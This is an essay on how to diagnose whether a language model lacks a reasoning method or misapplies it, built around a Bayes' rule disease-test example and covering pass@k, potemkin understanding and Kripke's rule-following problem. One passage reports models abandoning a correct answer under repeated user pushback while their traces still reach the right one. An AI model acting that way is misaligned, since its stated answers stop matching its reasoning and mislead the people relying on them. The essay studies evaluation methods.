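# Telling a missing method from a misapplied one in AI reasoning

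## What can go wrong between a sound method and a right answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text and answers questions by writing text of its own. People use such models to analyse medical results, contracts, physics problems and a great deal else. When an analysis comes out wrong, the model may lack a valid method for that kind of problem, or it may have the method and misapply it to the case. "Method" here means a general procedure that gives right answers whenever its conditions hold and the solver carries it out correctly. The two explanations call for different repairs, but they are hard to tell apart from outside, because they can produce the same wrong answer. (Linguists and psychologists know a close relative of this problem as the distinction between competence and performance.)

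### One positive test, many wrong answers

A disease affects 1% of people. A test for it detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Someone from the general population tests positive. What is the chance they have the disease?

The sound method is Bayes' rule. It divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share of people who test positive at all:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.09} = \frac{0.009}{0.0981} \approx 9.2\%$$

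That looks too low to most people, so it helps to count people instead. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) does this with the same three figures. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so 9 of the 98 positives are ill.

Here are five ways to get it wrong:

| Mistake | Calculation | Answer | Fault |
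|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "90% of ill people test positive" to mean "90% of positives are ill" | none | 90% | missing method |
| Writes 0.99 × 0.09 as 0.891 | 0.009 / 0.900 | 1.0% | execution slip |
| Reads 9% as the share of healthy people the test correctly clears | 0.009 / 0.9099 | 0.99% | binding fault |
| Uses the 1% rate for a patient from a clinic where 30% have the disease | 0.009 / 0.0981 | 9.2% (should be 81%) | condition fault |
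| Works out 9.2%, then reports the chance of being healthy | 1 − 0.092 | 90.8% | reporting fault |

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) counts the 90% answer, the "inverse fallacy", among the most prominent errors in this kind of problem. The answer doesn't use Bayes' rule, so it looks like a missing method. But strictly speaking, a method is missing only if the model cannot produce or use it under any fair test, and one bad answer is far from enough to show that. A solver who knows Bayes' rule well could still reverse the conditional probability once when reading the question.

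Everything else in the table is an application fault: the solver has the method and goes wrong in using it. (Published error taxonomies, such as the five-class scheme of Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, draw the lines a little differently.)

An execution slip is an error in carrying out a step that the solver rightly chose and set up. Here, a decimal point moved. Slips are weak evidence about what a model can do. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count identical items in increasingly long rows. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong count was an isolated slip rather than the point where counting broke down.

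A binding fault means choosing the right method but putting the wrong quantities or facts of the case into it. In the 0.99% answer, the arithmetic is correct, but the solver has misread what the 9% refers to. People also struggle with this step. *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems* describes picking out the relevant numbers and translating them into the formula as particularly difficult when the numbers are too abstract to mean anything to the reader.

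A condition fault means using a method where its conditions do not hold, or failing to use it where they do. Combining the 1% rate with the test's error rates works for someone from the general population, but not for a patient from a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. That patient's real chance of having it is 0.27/0.333, or 81%. Every line of the 9.2% calculation is correct for the original question, but the result is too low for this patient by a factor of nearly nine.

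Hefter and colleagues describe a demonstration by Germany's public health institute using a rapid Covid test that detected 80% of infections and gave a negative result for 98% of healthy people. A positive result meant a 2.0% chance of infection when 0.05% of people had the virus, but an 81.6% chance when 10% had it.

The line between a binding fault and a condition fault is thin, and one could argue that the clinic case is a binding fault because the wrong disease rate was put in the slot. A solver makes a binding fault by misreading a figure, and a condition fault by reading it correctly but failing to notice that the patient falls outside the population it describes. Rereading the numbers will catch only the misreading.

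The two answers near 1% come from a lost decimal point (1.0%) and a misread sentence (0.99%). Both mistakes turn the test into one that flags healthy people about as often as ill ones. Such a test carries no information, so the answer falls back to the 1% that held before anyone took it. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, 2020) lists typical wrong strategies from earlier studies, and two more of these also give about 1%: multiplying 1% by 90% and stopping there (0.9%), and repeating the disease rate (1%). All four mistakes give an answer that rounds to 1%, and the last two don't use Bayes' rule at all.

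Binder and colleagues point out that a task designer can often choose the figures so that a wrong answer reveals the faulty procedure that produced it. But someone has to think of the faulty procedures in advance, and the figures above come directly from the medical education literature.

The overlap also occurs outside Bayes' rule. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers to school word problems and had a language model invent lines of reasoning that would lead to each one. After filtering, 1,848 problems had at least one plausible line of reasoning left, and 52.6% of those had two or more based on different misconceptions. Models both wrote and judged the reasoning, so the study shows that different misconceptions can lead to the same wrong answer, but not that pupils actually reason in these ways.

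In that experiment, a model acting as judge gave 67.3% of the invented routes the top score for realism, but only 42.9% of them led a second model back to the wrong answer they were meant to explain. Some of that shortfall is surely due to the second model's own mistakes. Even so, an explanation of an error should lead to the same wrong answer, however natural it sounds.

### Traces, and answers that do not match them

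Written working would settle many of these cases. If the page has "0.99 × 0.09 = 0.891" on it, the error is a misplaced decimal point. Most current models write out reasoning before or with their answer, and this text is called the trace, or chain of thought. But some companies show users only a summary of the trace, and the trace itself may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace that does is called faithful.

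A trace also reveals reporting faults, where the final answer does not match the reasoning before it. In a simple example from *TrAC* (2026), the trace reaches x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8, though the reasoning supports 10. In the disease example, a solver might correctly compute 9.2% but report the 90.8% chance of being healthy. Someone who had never heard of Bayes' rule would give an answer less than a percentage point away, so the two errors are hard to tell apart without the trace.

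Reporting faults occur in real models under mild social pressure. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) let models answer a question and then pushed back for eight rounds with no new evidence. In one exchange, the user asked only "Are you sure?" Qwen3-32B's trace worked through the options again and correctly concluded C, but the model answered D. On two multiple-choice sets, when this model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still concluded the right answer about half the time. With the reasoning mode off, the figure was 13% to 15%. Switches were uncommon, so the true share with reasoning on could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Scoring only the answers would have counted all the cases where the trace was right as failures of reasoning.

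### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A wrong method can also give a right answer. One of the wrong strategies on Binder and colleagues' list is to subtract the false-positive rate from the detection rate (90% − 9% = 81%). This method is unsound because it ignores how common the disease is, but for the clinic patient it happens to give the right answer to the nearest percent. Anyone marking by the answer key would award full credit, and would discover the error only with a patient from a group where the disease is more or less common.

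In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of these, 130 had a right answer and clean reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. Those 24 are about one in six of the right answers, which probably overstates how often the reasoning was bad, because the annotators marked any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it.

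Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report higher numbers. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers scored as correct came from what they class as invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits. These figures should be read with caution, because the automatic detector agreed with human experts only about three quarters of the time, and it missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated the size of the primes and tried nearby candidates until a set worked. Ren and colleagues call this a hack, although the multiplication proves the answer, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Whether the model did anything wrong depends on what the problem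 was meant to test.

Sometimes the fault is in the answer key rather than the model. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 questions from their source, a well-known benchmark, and found 16 where the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The physicists who carried out the audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore first checked whether each question and its reference solution were sound, and only then decided whether the model or the grader had erred. This is the right order because it avoids diagnosing a fault in the model when the key is wrong.

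### Many tries at one problem

A language model builds its text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable pieces are picked. The same question, asked ten times, can therefore produce ten different traces and several different answers. The model starts fresh each time, so earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A teacher can't repeat a question this way, because a pupil remembers the first attempt.

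The usual summary of repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. With k = 1 it is just the average success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

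for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model answers the disease question ten times and gets it right twice. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 56 of them use only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tempting shortcut is to take the 20% success rate and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

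A model can solve far more problems with many tries than with one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early code-writing model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. A version with extra training solved 77.5% when given 100 samples per problem. The paper shows three problems on which a single sample succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten tries at the second would produce at least one success about 84% of the time, and a hundred tries at the third would do so about 39% of the time. All these figures assume, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, that each sample is an independent draw for the same prompt, so they don't cover showing the model its mistake and asking again.

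*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. For example, random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it treats pass@k as a direct test of whether the correct reasoning path exists anywhere among the outputs a model might produce.

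*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes fixing this by counting a sample only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If one of the two right answers above had an incorrect trace, pass@5 would drop from 78% to 50%. But this method requires a judge for the traces. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) planted a wrong number in the middle of correct solutions, and three model judges accepted the damaged versions about as often as the clean ones.

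An evaluator can learn more from repeated sampling than from a single answer. If the model writes out Bayes' rule in full and reaches 9.2% in two tries out of ten, it can produce the method, even if it fails in the other eight. If all ten answers are 90%, the model is more likely to lack the method, though a different wording of the question might still elicit it.

### Who needs to know

A developer who sees a wrong answer has to choose a remedy that fits its cause. More training on Bayes' rule may fix the 90% answer, and a calculator would fix the lost decimal point. Neither would help with the clinic patient, where a calculator would also give 9.2%. Teachers face the same choice. Hefter and colleagues argue that firm misconceptions need different instruction from gaps in knowledge, and that marking answers right or wrong cannot distinguish the two.

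A score can lead an evaluator to underestimate or overestimate a model's capability. If a model fails nine times in ten through slips, someone who can check its answers can still get correct ones by sampling repeatedly, which matters a good deal if the ability is dangerous. A model that succeeds by subtracting 9 from 90 has less ability than its score suggests.

The user usually has one answer, perhaps a trace, and limited time. Checking the arithmetic comes naturally, but it catches only execution slips. Comparing the inputs with the original documents catches binding faults, and comparing the last line of the trace with the stated answer catches reporting faults. None of these checks would help the clinic patient's doctor, who needs to ask where the 1% came from and whether it applies to the clinic's patients.

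## Deciding what counts as having the method

Before calling a method missing or misapplied, an evaluator has to decide what counts as having it. For Bayes' rule, an evaluator could credit any model that can write down and explain the rule. A stricter evaluator could require the model to solve a problem with it at least some of the time. A more generous one could credit a model that currently fails but would succeed if a specific obstacle, such as a ban on written working, were removed. These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same model, and each is wrong in some cases.

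### Being able to state the method

Asking for a definition is an easy test to give, and teachers generally trust it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why the test works on people, then checks whether it works on language models.

A concept such as "haiku" sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid examples. Call the correct sorting f\*. Someone who misunderstands haikus sorts by a different function f, for instance one that expects lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. People only misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every mistaken version. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A set S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

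$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

The guarantee covers only human interpretations. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way no person does, answer every keystone question correctly, and still have the wrong f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only facades.

They took a correct definition as the keystone and asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

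| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether a text is an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate: write an example under set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two numbers in the top row differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling the rate gives guessing a score of 1. The other two rates are plain error rates.

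A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers and making them harder to read. That's fair for classification, but the post is wrong to halve all three columns. In game theory, each model generated one example for each of nine concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. Doubling a whole number of ninths always gives an even number of ninths, so this rate can't have been doubled.

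The post's other, more serious complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would define a concept well and then apply it so badly, but they support this with selected examples of model errors and didn't give people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that no human who can give the definition would fail in these ways.

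It's also unclear how many of the failures come from misunderstanding the concept. A game theory prompt could ask for a 3×3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to meet all these requirements. For psychological biases, the classification task used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was the majority vote of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 disagreed with that key about 31% of the time, yet it made no errors when generating or editing examples of the same biases. Some of those disagreements probably reflect ambiguous posts.

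Mancoridis and colleagues also built a test that needs no human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades both versions in separate queries, and every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a failure. The overall failure rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were failures.

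"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats the rate at which a model rejects its own answers as a lower bound on potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and wrong answers that get a passing grade go uncounted. The rate is therefore a lower bound on mistakes, but it isn't a lower bound on missing methods, because a single arithmetic slip by the model as author or grader counts as much as a misunderstood concept.

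In a simpler check, models generated examples and non-examples of a concept and later classified their own output. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

Nobody seems to have rerun the study on 2026 models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer a world's rules, restate them in working form and make predictions. The researchers worried most that models would describe the physics correctly and then compute the wrong numbers, but this never happened in 45 numerical predictions. Models still failed in other ways. In two of its five trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted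 it when rewriting it for use. Fifteen trials are too few to rule out a modest gap between stating a rule and using it, but these results show no sign of a gap as large as in 2025.

A model can also state a method correctly and then give a wrong answer because it makes a mistake substituting the numbers or calculating. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models school word problems and asked for a general formula. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, which gives (a − b − c)d. The model then had to apply its own formula to a new story with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas out of 214 and got the right answer with 181 of them. When the researchers widened the range of the numbers, it got only 90 right. The formulas hadn't changed,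 so the extra failures came from substitution and calculation. These are application faults, even though a potemkin-style score would count them as signs that the model only appeared to understand.

Interpreting the gap between stating a method and using it also requires both scores. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy at using a character's beliefs from its accuracy at identifying them. A gap near zero could mean that the model is good at both or bad at both.

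Stating a method is weak evidence of being able to use it, and isn't necessary for using it. Someone who counts 9 ill people among 98 people who tested positive has used the logic of Bayes' rule, even if they couldn't write down the formula.

### Is the gap built into the architecture?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, accepts that models often explain methods they can't reliably carry out. In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked to explain how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and got the same comparison right as an illustration. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to three features of how language models are built.

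A language model turns each token, a small piece of text, into a list of numbers, and training has to find a list that works in every context where the token appears. "9.11" can be a decimal, a date or a software version. When Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat complete the phrase "9.11 is a", it produced words like "day" and "tragedy", while for "9.9 is a" it produced "number" and "decimal".

The feed-forward network is the part of each layer that does much of the calculating. The kind Zhang analyses can only compute functions made of straight-line pieces. Multiplication isn't such a function, so the network can approximate it within a limited range but can't compute it exactly for all numbers.

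The last is the training objective. A model learns to predict the next token, and an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication are just two kinds of text to predict. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms (an instruction, an equation and a short story with the result) and compared LLaMA2's internal representations of them. The representations of the instructions formed clusters well away from those of the other two forms.

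The clusters are very weak evidence that the architecture is to blame. An instruction and an equation use different words and symbols, so any representation sensitive to wording would separate them. The clusters would support the split-brain account only if the distance between them predicted where the model fails.

The multiplication argument is sound, but it only covers what a network can do in one pass. People can't multiply two five-digit numbers at a glance either. The school method breaks the problem into single-digit products and carries, which are small and bounded, and a model can do the same by writing out its working. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that each extra token a model writes expands what it can compute. Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or explicit reasoning scaffolds,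 and regards reasoning training as compensation that leaves the bottleneck in place. That may be true, but compensation is enough for someone who needs the answer to a multiplication problem.

The potemkin study compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but extra training in reasoning. If the architecture fixed the size of the gap, the two should score about the same. R1 contradicted itself about a third as often as V3 (0.04 against 0.13 on the doubled scale), but it failed at editing more often (0.52 against 0.36). Training clearly changes the gap, though not always for the better. Zhang's account is plausible for answers given without any working, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a claim about what language models can do in general.

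### Getting it right some of the time

A model can get a right answer by luck or by a shortcut, so one correct use does not prove that it has the method. Requiring at least one still seems better than relying on what the model says about the method, because it tests performance.

Luck matters most when a question has few possible answers. Barman and colleagues, for example, posed yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether some points lie on one line. They supplied the rule and asked for the working. OLMo-2-32B gave a correct answer with sound working only 17.6% of the time, although random guessing would get half the answers right.

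A shortcut, like the subtraction that happened to work for the clinic patient, gives right answers on the cases in the test and fails on others. Recalling an answer works for any question in the training data. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the original word problems may have been in their models' training data.

The range of cases tested also matters. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely English sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure is the same for both. An evaluator who tested only likely sentences would greatly overestimate how well GPT-4 decodes.

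But a model that gets the right answer by an unexpected method hasn't always taken a shortcut. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, the models had to add two numbers by a specified procedure, digit by digit, and write out every intermediate state. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record of the procedure. The other 66 are too many to be lucky guesses, so the model must have had another way of adding or made mistakes in the record that didn't affect the sum. The relevant score is 90 if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can add five-digit numbers, and 24 if the question is whether it can follow the specified procedure.

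Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the error of dismissing a solution because people would do it differently. Competence depends on whether the procedure generalises. In their example, a model that had memorised a giant table of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums outside the table. A model that used its own general algorithm would be competent, however strange the algorithm looked.

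One correct use therefore shows that a model has a method only if luck is unlikely, the known shortcuts would have failed, and either the working or the choice of cases points to the method. Even then, it doesn't show how often the model will succeed.

### Removing the obstacles

Under the remaining standard, a model has a method if it would use the method correctly once certain obstacles were gone. This standard comes from the distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that we should draw the same distinction when comparing people and machines.

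Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence without referring to underlying knowledge, because that term sounds rather human. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Factors that keep a system from performing as well as its competence allows are called auxiliary factors, and they describe three kinds in language models.

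Some failures come from the task. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing grammar. An evaluator can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or can measure directly which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The direct measurement generally gave results as good or better, because answering the question also requires the skill of reporting a judgement about a sentence. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such questions can't establish that a model lacks the grammar. Their six models are old now, and many companies no longer let outsiders see the probabilities, which makes the direct method harder to use.

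Others are limits on computation, like having to do long division without paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. It was given a passage about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" to fill the gap. With more repetitions and no further training, it switched to "glow sticks".

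The last kind is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. Some networks had already formed a general mechanism for it but still answered new sums poorly because memorised answers interfered. They answered new sums well only once training had removed the memorised answers.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin turn this way of thinking into an explicit definition, their conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has the ability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Requiring reliability rules out luck. A language model has no obvious equivalent of trying, so an evaluator has to translate "tried" into prompts, settings and tools. The definition works well for the common case of a model that uses Bayes' rule correctly when told to but never uses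 it unprompted. Such a model has the ability, and its failures are condition faults.

The weak point is the choice of which obstacles to remove. If the evaluator may remove anything, every model counts as having every method. The model that answers 90% may well get 9.2% when given the formula and three worked examples, but that result doesn't settle whether the missing formula was an obstacle or the method itself.

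Researchers have had this argument about letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which is a different skill from analogy and one that language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

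Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. This test is sensible in principle, but applying it requires knowing what each part does, and evaluators rarely know that about a large model. In this case, the answer arguably depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone interested in analogies in ordinary prose can treat counting as auxiliary, but for someone who needs a model to work with unfamiliar orderings, keeping track of positions is part of the task.

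### When is a systematic error an error?

There is a deeper objection to defining a method by what a model would do. It comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the background. Imagine someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more. Everyone assumes they have been following the rule for addition. But all their past answers also fit a rule that Kripke calls quaddition:

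$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic replies that they should have said 5, because they have been "quadding" all along, following a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. This is obviously silly, but if it's false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is.

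A natural answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, even before anyone asked. On this view, known as dispositionalism, the rule someone follows is fixed by the answers they would give. Kripke's argument from error runs as follows:

1. Suppose the rule a system follows is whichever one fits the answers it is disposed to give.
2. Some systems are disposed to give wrong answers in a regular way. Some people, for example, forget to carry in certain sums.
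3. Some other function fits all of those answers, including the wrong ones.
4. By premise 1, the system is following that other function, and by that function its answers are right.
5. But the person who forgets to carry is adding badly. They aren't doing something else well.
6. So premise 1 is false.

If a model always gives the detection rate when asked for the chance of disease, its dispositions fit "Bayes' rule, badly applied" and "report the detection rate, perfectly applied" equally well. Anyone who defines the method by the model's answers alone has to choose the second description, and so can't count an error as a fault in application if it is regular enough.

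The usual reply is that the rule is fixed by what the person would answer under ideal conditions, with full attention and unlimited time and memory. Kripke objected that this is circular if "ideal" just means the conditions under which people give the correct sum. The sceptic can also redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

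Some dispositionalists therefore also count a person's disposition to correct their own answers. Someone who forgot to carry will usually withdraw the answer after checking it, whereas a committed quadder won't. Evaluators can use this reply more easily than the others, because models can also check their answers. But it fails when no check leads the model to correct the error.

Other philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that can't be reduced to anything else, which may be right but gives an evaluator nothing to measure. Kripke's own solution, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that we say someone means addition when their answers agree often enough with those of our community. Barman and colleagues note that this fits models poorly, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which they describe as a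 frozen record of judgements.

They also take from Kripke the practical lesson that success on a finite set of problems doesn't show that a model has learned the general rule. Small models that they trained on addition do look rather like quadders. Their scores are near-perfect on numbers up to the length seen in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. They propose testing whether a rule holds up as the problems grow, but that test also uses a finite set of problems, so the sceptic could object to a perfect score on 35-digit numbers just as much as to one on five-digit numbers.

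An evaluator doesn't have to refute Kripke's sceptic, who agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 but asks what makes it true that a person means addition. An evaluator who specifies that the task is addition and how large the numbers are can say whether an answer is right without settling what the model means by a plus sign.

The pattern of errors can then help distinguish a method that is applied with occasional slips from one that stops working beyond a certain length. With the digit-by-digit procedure, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones. If the chance of a slip were the same at every digit, accuracy at seven times the length would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. With 100 problems at each length, 39% is compatible with that. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation predicts 25%, so something other than a constant rate of slips must have caused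 its failure.

### Applying a rule is a skill too

Kripke asks what determines which rule someone is following, while Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher writing in the 1940s, asked what it takes to apply one. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, a person would have to choose the right rule and see how it applies to the case. Both can be done well or badly, so doing them intelligently would mean consulting another rule, and so on without end, and nobody could ever act. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist entirely of knowing facts and rules, and that at some point a person must be able to act without consulting a rule.

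For a language model, this means that stating the method better won't always fix how the model applies it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra answered questions about contracts in which a key term had a special definition elsewhere in the document. When the definition was added, about half of its initial errors remained. The paper also distinguishes knowing how to apply a definition from knowing when to look for one. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) similarly distinguishes picking the wrong rule from a list from picking the right rule and carrying it out badly. Models also sometimes correctly judge that a formula is invalid for a problem and then use it anyway.

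Ryle's point also helps with a borderline case. Suppose a model can recite Bayes' rule perfectly but has never used it successfully, even with reasonable help. The model knows a fact about Bayes' rule, but it makes little sense to say that it has the method and misapplies it every time. Having a method should require at least some successful use. An application fault is then a failure to do something the model can do elsewhere.

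### A criterion to write down before testing

None of the three standards works alone, but an evaluator can combine the useful parts by specifying four things in advance: the method, the range of cases, the permitted aids and the required reliability. For the disease question, the specification might look like this:

- **Method:** Combine the disease rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate by Bayes' rule or an equivalent, such as counting people.
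- **Range:** One disease and one test, with disease rates from 0.1% to 50%, given as percentages or as counts. Some questions include a second disease rate for a group the patient doesn't belong to.
- **Aids:** Written working and a calculator. No formula or worked examples in the prompt, and one attempt per question.
- **Reliability:** At least 90% of new questions answered correctly, with working that uses the method.

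The words "or an equivalent" guard against mechanistic chauvinism. Using a wide range of disease rates shows whether a model is relying on the subtraction shortcut, and including a second disease rate shows whether it notices which population the patient comes from. The calculator prevents most arithmetic slips, so an evaluator who cares about unaided arithmetic should leave it out. The aids also determine what is being tested, because the same model may pass with an added harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, and fail without one. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the whole system can have a capacity that the model alone lacks.

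The reliability figure determines how many questions the test needs. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get 29 independent questions in a row right only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence that the true rate is above 90%. If one mistake is allowed, the test needs 46 questions. Ten right answers in a row are much weaker evidence, because a model with a 90% success rate would manage that 35% of the time.

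A model can fall short of the bar and still have the method. One that uses Bayes' rule properly in 15 of 29 questions plainly has it. Even a model that never uses the rule in 29 questions could have a true success rate of nearly 10%, so the evaluator should try other wordings and aids before calling the method missing.

Evaluators have to write all of this down before asking the first question, because afterwards it is too easy to blame a failure on an obstacle or dismiss a success as a shortcut. If the aids had been fixed in advance, the dispute over shuffled alphabets would have produced two separate results, one with a Python interpreter and one without.

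## Supplying the knowledge or the procedure and seeing which errors remain

An evaluator who suspects that a model lacks a fact or a formula can put it in the prompt and ask the question again. If the error disappears, the model failed because it couldn't access that information. If the error remains, the model had the information it needed but used it incorrectly.

Suppose the model that answered 90% to the disease question answers 9.2% once the prompt contains Bayes' rule. It may never have learned the rule (a missing method), or it may have learned it but not used it unprompted (a condition fault). The main limit of the test is that success with help doesn't show which of these happened.

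The choice of help matters too. Putting Bayes' rule in the prompt won't help with the clinic patient, because the model already uses it. Adding "use the disease rate for the group the patient comes from" probably would. But that instruction supplies the step the model missed, so we learn little from a right answer about whether the model could have chosen the correct rate alone.

The test also needs a control in which the model is asked again without the formula. Models sample their answers, so some errors disappear on a second try with no help. Without the control, an evaluator would credit the formula with fixing those errors too.

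### The same facts in harder questions

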